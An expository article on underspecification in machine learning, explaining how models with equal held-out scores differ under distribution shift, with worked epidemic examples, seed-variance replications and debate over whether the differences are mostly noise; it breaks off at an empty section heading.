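# Underspecified machine-learning models in production: how they pass validation, what harm they do, and what monitoring can catch

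## How a model can pass its tests and still be the wrong one

A procedure for producing machine-learning models is underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on the standard test but behave differently in use. A hospital or bank that receives one of these models can't tell from its good score whether another run of the same procedure would have served it better. The fullest account of the problem is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022). *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses the word differently, for vague prompts to coding models.

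### Pipelines, seeds and held-out tests

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a photograph of a retina, and returns an output, such as a probability of disease. It computes the output using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by a training program. The program starts from some set of weights, then repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the known answers for a collection of examples and adjusts the weights to shrink the errors. The *pipeline* is the whole procedure that ends in a released model. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, lists its parts as the data, the preprocessing, the class of functions under consideration, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the validation protocol. Validation is part of the pipeline because it determines which models are released.

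Training also involves chance. Most programs start the weights at random values and feed in the examples in random order. The computer generates these random choices from a single number, the *random seed*. Changing the seed gives a different model, even when everything else stays fixed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) compared five seeds, including the supposedly lucky 42, on thirteen language tasks and found that none was best on every task.

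To test a model, engineers set part of their data aside before training and score the model on that part alone. The score on this *held-out test* is the model's average error across the held-out cases. Engineers use it to estimate the expected error, which they cannot observe because it is the average error over endless further cases of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions under which the estimate is valid. The held-out cases must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be independent draws from one fixed source; and there must be enough of them.

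When those conditions hold, the likely gap between the test score and the expected error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on 1,000 cases will usually be within about two percentage points of its true accuracy, and its score on 10,000 cases within about 0.6.

But the guarantee covers only more data from the same source. For example, MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits drawn from US government data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, reports that in the original data, Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the test digits. The creators of MNIST shuffled the two groups together and split them again. A held-out score on MNIST therefore estimates accuracy on a mixture of the two groups. It can't show whether a model trained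 only on the employees' handwriting could read the students', which the original split could test.

Even a slight change in the source of the data can lower accuracy. Although researchers followed the original procedures when they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, every model they tried scored substantially lower on the new images.

An average also doesn't show which cases a model gets right. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two models that each get six out of ten questions right, one the first six and the other the last six, so that both are right on only 20% of the questions. The real models they tested differed much less. They trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, five times on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, changing only the seed. Accuracy stayed close to 85%, but any two of the resulting models gave different answers to about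 one question in twenty on average.

### The models a pipeline could have returned

The definition of underspecification needs only a little notation. Write L(f) for the expected error of a model f on data from the training source, and L* for the lowest expected error of any model within the pipeline's reach. Pick a tolerance ε, small enough that nobody would reject a model over it. The *equally validated models* are all those for which

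L(f) ≤ L* + ε.

Some papers, including *A 6 or a 9?* (2025), call this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. The pipeline is underspecified when models in the set behave differently in ways that matter to their users. Training returns one of these models, and which one depends on whatever the pipeline leaves unspecified. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, list the random seed, the order of the data and even the hardware as such factors.

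A larger test does not solve this problem. More held-out cases let engineers shrink ε and reject models that are slightly worse on average, but the scores of two models with the same expected error will differ only by chance, however large the test.

D'Amour and Heller describe the problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces. A team building a tool for skin disease presumably wants it to work on both dark and light skin, and with next year's camera as well as last year's. If the team checks only average accuracy on held-out photographs, that is the only requirement the pipeline enforces, and it would return a model that meets the others only by luck.

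Models that perform equally well can be very different from each other. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a search for models that perform well on METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset, but rely on different genes from the models already found. After ten baseline runs, the search produced three more high-performing models whose important genes did not overlap with those of the ten. This suggests that measuring underspecification by changing the seed calls for some caution, since the ten runs seem to have found only a small part of the range of good models. The paper also proposes, as future work, a possible way to gauge underspecification by repeatedly searching for models that differ from those already found and tracking how soon accuracy drops. If it drops at once, the pipeline may not be underspecified.

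### An epidemic that several models fit equally well

D'Amour and colleagues explain the idea with an epidemic model small enough to work by hand. The SIR model divides a population into people who are susceptible, infectious or removed (recovered or dead). Its two parameters are β, the number of people one infectious person infects per day while nearly everyone is susceptible, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. A fraction 1/D of infectious people recover or die each day, so early in the outbreak the number of infectious people grows at the rate β − 1/D.

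The first few weeks of case counts let a forecaster estimate the growth rate, β − 1/D, but not the transmission rate β and the infectious period D separately. If the growth rate is 0.1 a day, so that cases double about every seven days, the data fit both β = 0.2 with D = 10 (0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1) and β = 0.6 with D = 2 (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1). Starting from ten infectious people, both versions predict about 27 after ten days and 74 after twenty. Testing them on held-out early days would not distinguish them, because they agree on those days too.

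They come apart later. The eventual size of the epidemic depends on the reproduction number R = βD, the number of people whom one case infects in a wholly susceptible population. R is 2 for the first pair of values and 1.2 for the second. Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, derive the height of the peak in a few steps. Let S and I be the shares of the population that are susceptible and infectious. The quantity

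S + I − (ln S)/R

stays constant throughout the epidemic. At the start S is close to 1 and I is close to 0, so the constant is 1. Infections peak when S has fallen to 1/R, the point at which each case infects exactly one other person. Putting S = 1/R into the expression and solving for I gives a peak of

1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

The table applies this formula to three pairs of values that fit the early data equally well. The last column uses Gog and Hollingsworth's formula for the total size of an epidemic.

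| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth (per day) | R | Infectious at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 15.3% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.3% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 31% |

In a city of a million people, the first row means about 153,000 people infectious at the same time, and the last row about 15,000. *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics* (Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala, 2026) ties the peak directly to health-care demand, so a hospital planner would want to know which row to believe. The planner can't determine this from the early counts, because with the growth rate fixed at g, R equals 1 + gD, and each assumed infectious period D gives a different forecast. A training program that starts from a random guess at D will end at a pair of R and D that fits the counts, but which pair depends on the guess.

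Here, one piece of outside knowledge is enough to pick out a row, because doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious. For a neural network with millions of weights, it is usually much less clear what to measure.

### Shift, structural failure and underspecification

Models disappoint after release for several reasons, and the repairs differ.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It occurs, for example, when a clinic buys a new camera or its patients are older than those in the training set. The term describes only the data and doesn't imply that any particular model will perform well or badly on it.

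In a *structural failure*, the training data or the target is wrong for the use, so all the models from the pipeline go wrong together. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of surgical ink. Doctors mark suspicious moles before removing them, so ink and skin cancer tend to appear together in clinical photographs. Treating ink as a sign of cancer therefore makes a model more accurate on such photographs. A pipeline that selects for this accuracy will favour models that do so, and retraining with a different seed will not fix the problem.

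Underspecification occurs when some of the models that validate equally well would have low expected error in use and others would have high expected error, and training has no particular tendency to return a good one. In structural failure, all of these models would have high expected error in use.

A team can distinguish structural failure from underspecification by retraining the failed model's pipeline several times, changing only the seed, and examining all the resulting models on the data where the first one failed. Models that fail in different ways indicate underspecification, while models that all fail in the same way suggest a structural failure. This method is better at confirming underspecification than at ruling it out because, as the METABRIC search showed, a handful of runs can miss whole regions of the set. If the failure is structural, the team has to change the data or the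 target. If the pipeline is underspecified, it can already produce a better model, and the team needs only a test that would pick it out. Such a test, built to check a behaviour that the held-out test does not check, is called a *stress test*.

Shift and underspecification often occur together, because shift often exposes the differences between models. Suppose two hypothetical models read scans. Model A is right 90% of the time for every kind of patient. Model B is right 90.8% of the time for most patients but only 50% of the time for a group that makes up 2% of the data. Both average about 90% on the held-out test. At a clinic where that group makes up half the patients, Model A still scores 90%, but Model B scores about 70%. Shift alone does not explain the failure, since Model A's accuracy did not change. The failure also depended on having released Model B, when the test average gave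 no reason to prefer either model.

Distribution shift and underspecification can each occur without the other, though. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, accuracy fell for all the models but their ranking stayed mostly the same, so the shift seems to have affected them about equally. At the original hospital, where the data hasn't shifted, Model B already fails half the patients in the small group, but there are too few of them to change the average much.

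### From training run to release

Teams have few chances to notice a poor model before it reaches users. A team usually trains several candidates with different settings or architectures, compares them on one held-out portion of the data, and scores the best one on a final portion it has not touched. Runestone Academy, a publisher of online textbooks, teaches this procedure. The procedure does not measure how much a candidate's score, or its behaviour elsewhere, would change on a second training run. Picard (2021) wrote in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* that reporting a single run had become common practice in computer vision as models and training sets grew. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) reviewed 85 recent papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. Zhou and colleagues report that 24 of the 85 relied on one fixed seed.

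Chance therefore partly determines which candidate wins. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) builds on an earlier estimate that in 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification, the claim to outperform a rival method has more than a 5% chance of being false. That estimate leaves out differences between seeds, and including them makes such claims even harder to support. These figures all describe published research. It is harder to see what companies do before a release, and some may well be more careful.

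An older worry about held-out tests is that a team that keeps reusing the same test ends up fitting its models to it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows that in the worst case, when each model builds on the scores of the ones before, the resulting error in the test scores grows with √(k/n) for k models and n test cases. When the models don't depend on earlier scores, the error grows no faster than √(log k / n). The rebuilt image tests gave little sign of the worst case, since models that scored better on the old test also scored better on the new one. Underspecification is a separate problem that would remain even on a test nobody had used before.

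After choosing a model, the team records a single score. Suppose the bar is 90% and the model scores 91%. A manager or a hospital committee approves it, largely because of that score, and the model goes into service. A second model from the same pipeline, trained with a different random seed and less accurate on older patients, could have scored the same 91% and been approved too. D'Amour and Heller point out that standard practice often treats two such models as equivalent. The worse model can be approved without anyone making a mistake, even when the data is clean and the test is run properly. Each retraining also produces another of the equally validated models, so a routine update can replace a good model with a poor one without changing the score.

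### Where the views part

Few people dispute the definition of underspecification, but they disagree about how much it matters. D'Amour and colleagues argue from experiments in imaging, language and medicine that equal test scores hide large differences in behaviour, and that this is a key reason why models fail in use. Others think the differences between training runs are mostly noise and that problems after release have other causes. A third view is that if two equally accurate models would give the same applicant opposite answers, which researchers call predictive multiplicity, the decision is arbitrary, and that this harms the applicant even if neither model is worse.

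The disagreement is partly about values, but evidence could help settle much of it. It is unresolved whether anyone can trace a real failure to underspecification rather than to distribution shift or bad data, and whether large language models have the problem in the same form. It is also unresolved whether monitoring after release can identify a poor model when the true outcomes arrive late or never, and whether the people in a position to notice such a model have the authority to withdraw it.

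## The view that equal test scores hide unequal models

A team of forty researchers led from Google, including Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and D. Sculley, made the strongest case that underspecification is a common and distinct cause of failure. They posted *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* in November 2020 and published the journal version in 2022. The models they trained are now old, so their numbers are only of historical interest. Researchers have since run similar experiments on newer models, including several in the second half of 2026. Most found the same pattern, but its strength varied considerably.

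### Why it would be a separate cause of failure

In a structural failure, such as the one caused by surgical ink, a model has to give up some held-out accuracy to behave well. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures involve no such trade-off, because the pipeline could have returned a well-behaved model with the same held-out accuracy.

If this view is right, a trivial change such as a new random seed should alter how a model behaves in use but not its held-out score. Developers should also be able to add the missing requirement to the pipeline with little or no loss of accuracy, because some of the equally validated models already meet it. The team's own experiments mostly test the prediction about seeds. A later study of prostate cancer is relevant to the prediction about accuracy.

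The team expects the problem to be common because a deep network has so many weights that training can reach a given accuracy in many ways. D'Amour and Heller report substantial variation in every domain they tested. That record is impressive, but the team chose the domains and the tests, and nobody has sampled pipelines at random to see how many are affected.

### The retraining experiment

In every experiment, the team runs one pipeline several times, changing only something that no user would care about, usually the seed. They confirm that the models have practically the same held-out score, then run the same stress tests on every model and compare the results.

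Some stress tests score the model separately on subgroups of cases, such as skin types or age bands. Others score it on shifted data, such as blurred photographs or scans from an unfamiliar camera. Contrastive tests use pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect. For example, if a model's output should not depend on gender, it should stay the same when "he" is changed to "she" in a sentence about a surgeon. Contrastive tests often take little effort to build because they need only a rule for altering the input. They can show what a model relies on even when nobody knows the right answer.

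The team looks at three properties of the spread in stress-test results, because a spread isn't enough by itself. The first is its size compared with the spread on the held-out test. The second is whether held-out scores predict stress-test scores. If they do, ordinary validation could identify the better models. The third is whether the differences are consistent, meaning that a model differs from the others in the same direction across many cases instead of making scattered errors.

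Changing the random seed is a deliberately small intervention. If it changes a model's behaviour, the pipeline doesn't determine that behaviour, but a lack of change proves little, as the METABRIC search showed.

### Photographs and medical images

In the best-known experiment, the team trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The fifty models averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The team then tested them on ImageNet-C, which contains the same test images damaged by, for example, blur or pixelation. On pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of fifty models would differ by roughly eleven points.

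Luck in the choice of test images can't explain this. When two equally good models get different cases right, their scores typically differ by about √(d/n) through chance alone, where n is the number of cases and d is the fraction that only one model gets right. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images, so even if d were one half, the typical gap would be about 0.3 percentage points.

A much larger model, BiT-L, gave a similar result. It was pretrained on 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Changing only the fine-tuning seed still produced models that reacted differently to damaged images, so extensive pretraining did not remove the effect.

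The medical experiments used changes that a clinic would actually meet, which are more realistic than pixelated photographs of birds. For diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, the team trained ten models that differed only in seed and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Their performance varied more on the new camera than one would expect from the standard test. On the four familiar camera types, the predicted probabilities of two of the models matched the true frequency of disease about equally well, but on the fifth the two models erred in visibly different ways.

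A second pipeline recognised common skin conditions from photographs. Its overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but its accuracy within particular skin types varied. This evidence is somewhat weaker because trained laypeople estimated each patient's skin type from old photographs, and D'Amour and Heller warn that some labels may be wrong.

Both were research pipelines, and the team validated them only on randomly held-out images. A company seeking approval for a medical device would normally have to do more, including external validation (testing on patients from elsewhere). The experiments therefore show the risk of stopping at the held-out test, but they don't establish that any approved device has the problem.

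### Language, kidneys and genes

Developers trained BERT, a widely used language model of the time, once on a large body of general text (pretraining) and then fine-tuned it for a particular task. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version twenty times, which gave them 100 models of similar accuracy. They measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation followed the real share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, which means that the real workforce statistics account for about a tenth of the variation in one model's associations and about half in another's. A firm using such a model to sort job applications might care a great deal which one it had, but it could not tell from the accuracy score.

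The kidney experiment tested models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. These records contain physiological signals, such as a rising level of waste products in the blood, and operational ones, such as the hour when a nurse drew the blood. Operational signals can be informative at the hospital that produced them, because doctors order extra tests for patients who worry them, but another hospital may schedule its tests differently. The team trained fifteen models, using several seeds and a few variants of the network, then altered the timing of the tests in the records. Models with similar held-out scores differed in how much their predictions changed, so some depended on test timing more than others.

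The genetic experiment is perhaps the cleanest, because its mechanism is known. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait or a disease. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so within one population a variant can stand in for its neighbour, and the choice between them is arbitrary. In another population the same neighbours may not be inherited together, and then the choice matters. The team built 1,000 scores by making these choices differently each time, then ranked them by performance in each of two populations. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.135, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation, so a score's rank in one population is almost no help in predicting its rank in the other. These scores are simple sums, so underspecification can arise without a neural network.

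### Replications in 2026

In the most thorough recent replication, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recogniser built on a language model. They trained it six times with different seeds, using 460 hours of recorded English from the LibriSpeech collection. The word error rate (roughly, the share of words the system gets wrong) differed between the best and worst runs by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different public collection.

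Of the six runs, the one with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, so a team choosing by held-out score would have released the worst one. This could happen by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence that good held-out scores predict bad behaviour. But it does show that the held-out scores failed to predict good behaviour, which is enough for D'Amour's argument.

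All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. When Ginjala and colleagues retrained with four of the seeds and no dropout, 78% of the spread in their main fairness measure remained. Most of the spread seems to come from presenting the same recordings in a different order, though the researchers did not rule out small random effects in the hardware.

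Their main interest was fairness. Among Black speakers, whom the system served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across seeds. The conventional method, which is to train one model and estimate uncertainty by resampling the test recordings, gave a 95% interval only 1.76 points wide. A report based on that method could mistake a chance effect of training for a property of the system.

The seed's effect was weaker with more varied data. Ginjala and colleagues compared it with the effect of a design choice, how strongly the system compresses audio. With 460 hours of clean speech, the seed produced the larger spread on 23 of 30 fairness comparisons. With 960 hours, which included more difficult recordings, it did so on only 6. Quantity alone doesn't explain this drop, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech had increased the seed's effect. A follow-up designed to separate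 variety from quantity was inconclusive.

Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) nearly repeated the eye experiment in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. They trained a grader on APTOS, a public collection of retinal images, and tested it without adjustment on another, Messidor-2. They measured its agreement with expert grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average kappa across four seeds was 0.882 on APTOS and 0.410 on Messidor-2.

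| Study | Runs | Measure of spread | Held-out | Elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues, pixelated images | 50 | Standard deviation, accuracy | 0.11 points | 2.4 points | about 22 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, 2-billion-weight model | 6 | Range, word error rate | 0.04 points | 8.57 points | about 200 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, 8-billion-weight model | 3 | Range, word error rate | 0.06 points | 2.66 points | about 45 |
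| Boumeshed and colleagues, Messidor-2 | 4 | Standard deviation, kappa | 0.009 | 0.057 | about 6 |

The ratios in the table somewhat overstate the evidence for this view. Models make more errors on a harder test, which gives them more room to differ, so we should expect some widening on any difficult data. Ginjala and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each spread by the average error rate on the same test. The corrected spread was 1.1% on easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. The increase from easy recordings to Common Voice is still large after the correction, at about 17-fold, compared with about 200-fold before it.

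The eye study also shows that underspecification can be real without being the main problem. On APTOS, the main model detected 92.7% of the patients who needed a referral. On Messidor-2, the four models detected between 16% and 35%. That difference would matter to a clinic, but even the best model missed about two in three patients who needed a referral. The average fall in kappa was about eight times the standard deviation between seeds. Boumeshed and colleagues also found that resetting the main model's decision thresholds with labelled Messidor-2 images raised its kappa only from 0.455 to 0.583. Most of the failure came from the change of dataset, which harmed every run, so choosing among those four models would not have repaired it.

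Results elsewhere are uneven. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, an October 2026 study of deaths in intensive care, found that variation between seeds was about eight times as large at outside hospitals as on internal data. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, from the same month, examined models that outline brain tumours on scans. For the tumour core in African scans, changing the seed mattered as much as switching between two rival systems, but it mattered far less for the whole tumour.

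Chest X-ray models provide a clearer counterexample. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of four pretrained models with three new seeds and averaged the results over five tests. Two of the models hardly changed, with standard deviations of 0.001 or less in AUROC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. A third varied slightly. The fourth, CheXWorld, had a standard deviation of 0.014, and its average over the new seeds was 0.579, against 0.616 for the original seed. Averaging over five tests may hide some variation, and the seeds varied only the fine-tuning. Even so, large seed effects are evidently not universal, so a team has to measure them in its own pipeline rather than rely on a figure from another.

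### Training several models and choosing among them

D'Amour and Heller propose that every team planning to deploy a model write its requirements as stress tests matched to the intended use. A skin-disease team might require accuracy on dark skin to come within three points of accuracy on light skin, and the diagnosis to stay the same when someone brightens the photograph. The team would then train several models, discard any that fail and choose among the rest.

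The gain from picking the best of several models is easy to estimate when their results follow a bell curve. On average, the best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical model, and the best of fifty about 2.25. On pixelated ImageNet photographs, where one standard deviation was 2.4 points, picking the best of ten would gain 3.7 points and picking the best of fifty 5.4. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few runs, which helps because each run of a large model is expensive.

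Several runs also give a fairer comparison between pipelines. Suppose the scores of two methods each vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so one method has to lead by more than about 2.3 points before the chance that it is really the worse one falls below 5%. A larger test set does not lower that figure. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* also allowed for finite test sets in its simulations and found that the lead had to exceed three points. The one-point assumption is a middling value from medical studies in which the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. Those studies used test sets of fewer than 200 patients. The paper predicts less variation on larger test sets and calls for a large experiment to check.

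A team can average the predictions of several models instead of choosing one. This often works well against run-to-run variation. In one of the medical studies, on spotting cancer in lymph nodes, averaging reduced the standard deviation from 0.024 to 0.005. Averaging helps less when models are used in unfamiliar places. The intensive-care researchers were already averaging five seeds, and their results at an outside hospital still depended heavily on which five they used. When they recombined the seeds 100 times, only 4 of 20 comparisons between versions of their model had the same winner every time.

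Neither averaging nor selection helps if every run has learned the same flawed solution, and ordinary training may keep returning to a few easy ones. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, demonstrated this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a vehicle and a piece of clothing. During training, all four pictures agreed with the correct label, so a model could learn from any of them. An ordinarily trained model learned from the digit alone. It was right 99.8% of the time when only the digit was informative, but generally no better than a coin toss when only one of the other pictures was.

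Their method forces models trained together to use different clues. For each image, a computer can work out how a model's output would respond to a tiny change in every pixel. This list of sensitivities is called the input gradient, written ∇f(x) for a model f and an image x. Two models that rely on the same pixels have gradients pointing the same way. The method adds a penalty to the training error of each pair of models,

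cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

which is 1 when the two gradients are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. Used alone, the penalty mostly produced models that each watched one or a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to the ways in which natural images really vary. With both penalties, eight models between them learned to use all four pictures. After some fine-tuning, the best model for each picture averaged 84.8% accuracy, close to the 85.5% that models reached when trained directly on the test conditions.

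The researchers then applied the method to Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals that models must classify as tumour or normal. They kept most of an existing network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. When they changed only the seed, accuracy at the unseen test hospitals barely moved from 68.4%. When they added the two penalties and a last round of refinement, the best model reached 82.5%. Ordinary retraining had not revealed that such a model was possible, and the same may be true of the steadier chest X-ray models.

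However, Teney and colleagues got the 82.5% figure by using the test hospitals' labels to pick the best model. Accuracy on the original data didn't identify that model, and the model that did best at one set of unseen hospitals was typically not the best at another. A realistic procedure therefore needs some labelled images from the place of use, which is the idea behind local validation. The sample can be small, since 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, ranked the models almost exactly as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.9987.

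### Adding what experts know

A team can also narrow the choice before training by building knowledge of the subject into the pipeline. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using the records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer. Their model predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. It sometimes predicted a better chance of survival for patients with a more advanced tumour than for otherwise identical patients with a less advanced one, which doctors found implausible.

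The researchers asked five clinicians how survival should change as each patient feature increased, all else being equal. After talking further with a clinical colleague, they settled on nine features, including age, tumour stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood, that should each only lower the predicted chance of survival as it increased. They trained one model with these nine constraints and one without. Both scored an AUROC of 0.77. As tumour stage or antigen level increased, the unconstrained model's predictions rose and fell erratically, while the constrained model's fell steadily.

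Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison on training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples at each size, to see whether the result depended on the amount of data. With 100 or 200 patients, the constraints improved performance. With more patients, the two kinds of model performed alike, but their predictions for individual patients never fully converged. Constraints that contradicted the doctors' knowledge made performance worse, so not every constraint could be added without reducing performance.

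The result fits D'Amour's prediction that adding a requirement should not lower test scores when a pipeline is underspecified. It doesn't establish that the constrained model is better for patients. That model's advantage is that it agrees with what doctors expect, and Vallon and colleagues did not test either model on later patients or follow its use in a clinic. They also mention noise and selection in the data as possible reasons for the strange curves. The odd behaviour persisted after training on more than 68,000 patients, which is at least compatible with the model having accurately learned a flaw in the records. This is also a single case, and a favourable one, because medicine has a long-established view of how an advanced tumour affects survival, while few people could specify how each pixel of a photograph should affect a prediction.

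A smaller experiment tested whether doctors could pick out the better-behaved model without knowing how the two differed. Six clinicians each reviewed 36 patients, comparing charts of the features behind each model's prediction and choosing the more sensible of the two. The more the models differed on a patient, the more often the clinicians chose the constrained one (p = 0.031). Expert judgment might therefore help choose between equally validated models even when nobody can write the rule down, although only one clinician reviewed each patient's charts.

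### What stress tests leave open

This works only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's result on one stress test was often a poor predictor of its result on another. For example, a ResNet-50 that was unusually accurate on pixelated images might do badly on motion-blurred ones. Robustness therefore does not seem to be a single quality that a team could measure with one convenient test, so each requirement needs its own test.

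Selecting a model is much harder when it must pass several unrelated tests. If half of a pipeline's models pass each test, one in 32 will pass five and about one in 1,000 will pass ten. A poorly matched test also helps little, as the genetic scores show. The best of 1,000 models would be a little over three standard deviations above the average in the population used to select it. With a correlation of 0.135 between populations, its expected advantage in the second is less than half a standard deviation.

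Small subgroups pose a different problem, because they are often the groups a team most wants to protect and the ones for which it has the fewest cases. If two equally good models differ on a fifth of 50 patients with a disease, the formula used earlier for ImageNet implies that chance will typically separate their scores by about six points. A team that picks the highest-scoring of ten models on such a test will mostly be selecting for luck.

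In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, a July 2026 paper, the share of diabetic patients over 50 whom the standard model detected ranged from 0.56 to 1.00 across five seeds. The researchers attribute these swings, which look like underspecification, to the small sample. The seed also changed which patients were in the test set, and 0.5556 is the score for finding five patients out of nine.

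A larger test set can show whether models really differ or only appear to by chance. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, which was possible because volunteers had already contributed thousands of labelled recordings. The uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the spread between seeds hardly changed, so the spread came from the models themselves. They also calculated that detecting a moderate difference in how two systems treat ethnic groups takes five training runs per system. For accents they estimated 94, which they describe as more than anyone will train.

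Tests also miss conditions that nobody thought to include, and even the known conditions produce many combinations. Five cameras, six skin types, four age bands and two sexes make 240, so testing each combination on 50 patients with the disease would require 12,000 such patients. That count leaves out lighting, other illnesses and newer cameras. Even passing every test is weaker evidence than it looks, because, as Teney and colleagues point out, a model from an underspecified pipeline can do well on unfamiliar data by accident while relying on something that will fail in the next setting.

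D'Amour and Heller acknowledge that the list can never be complete. They expect the requirements and the world to keep changing, and they describe stress testing as something a team has to repeat and revise. The team also has to repeat the selection after every routine retraining.

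## The view that differences between training runs are mostly noise

A sceptic can argue that differences between training runs are mostly noise, so training ten models and stress-testing each one isn't worth the expense. On this view, a new seed changes a test score mainly by luck, and a model that does well on the held-out test usually does well elsewhere. When a released model fails, the likely cause is bad data, a badly chosen target or a change of setting that would have harmed every run alike. Few researchers defend the whole position, and its parts come from separate lines of work. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) studied the claim about luck, and its results partly support both sides.

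### Lucky seeds

Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed between runs of the same length. The networks trained longest, for 64 passes through the data, averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. The best of them scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst. That is a large gap for CIFAR-10, where less than one point separated the two leading methods for most of the benchmark's history.

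Jordan split the test images into two halves to check whether the highest-scoring networks were really better. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. A team that keeps retraining until it gets a good score is therefore mostly picking a seed that happens to suit its test images.

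Jordan explains this with a model of independent errors, in which each test image has its own fixed probability of being misclassified in a training run, regardless of the results on other images. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the errors are independent, 22.0% (0.362 × 0.607) should get both right, and 21.8% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from this prediction by more than two percentage points.

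With n independent coins, the variance of the test score between runs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The small excess is evidence of real differences between the networks. Subtracting the variances puts the standard deviation of their true accuracy on new images from the same source at about 0.03 points (√(0.149² − 0.145²)).

The amount of luck is also predictable, because of a property called calibration. If 30% to 40% of the runs label certain photographs "cat", then about 30% to 40% of those photographs really are cats. Suppose a task has two classes and a fraction q of the runs call an image positive. Under calibration, such images are truly positive with probability q. A run is wrong if it answers "positive" for a negative image or the reverse, which happens with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The variance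 of the coin is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. So when real differences are negligible, the variance of the test score is about

(error rate) / 2n.

For a pipeline with a 10% error rate on 1,000 test cases, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the spread almost perfectly. A developer can therefore estimate from a single run how much scores should vary by chance between seeds, and worry only if they vary more.

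Changing one starting weight slightly can make networks differ almost as much as changing the seed does. Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed but multiplied one starting weight in one network of each pair by 1.001. After long training, the two disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks from different seeds. Training seems to amplify any disturbance, however small, so that the network makes different errors but nearly the same number of them.

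### Where the differences are real

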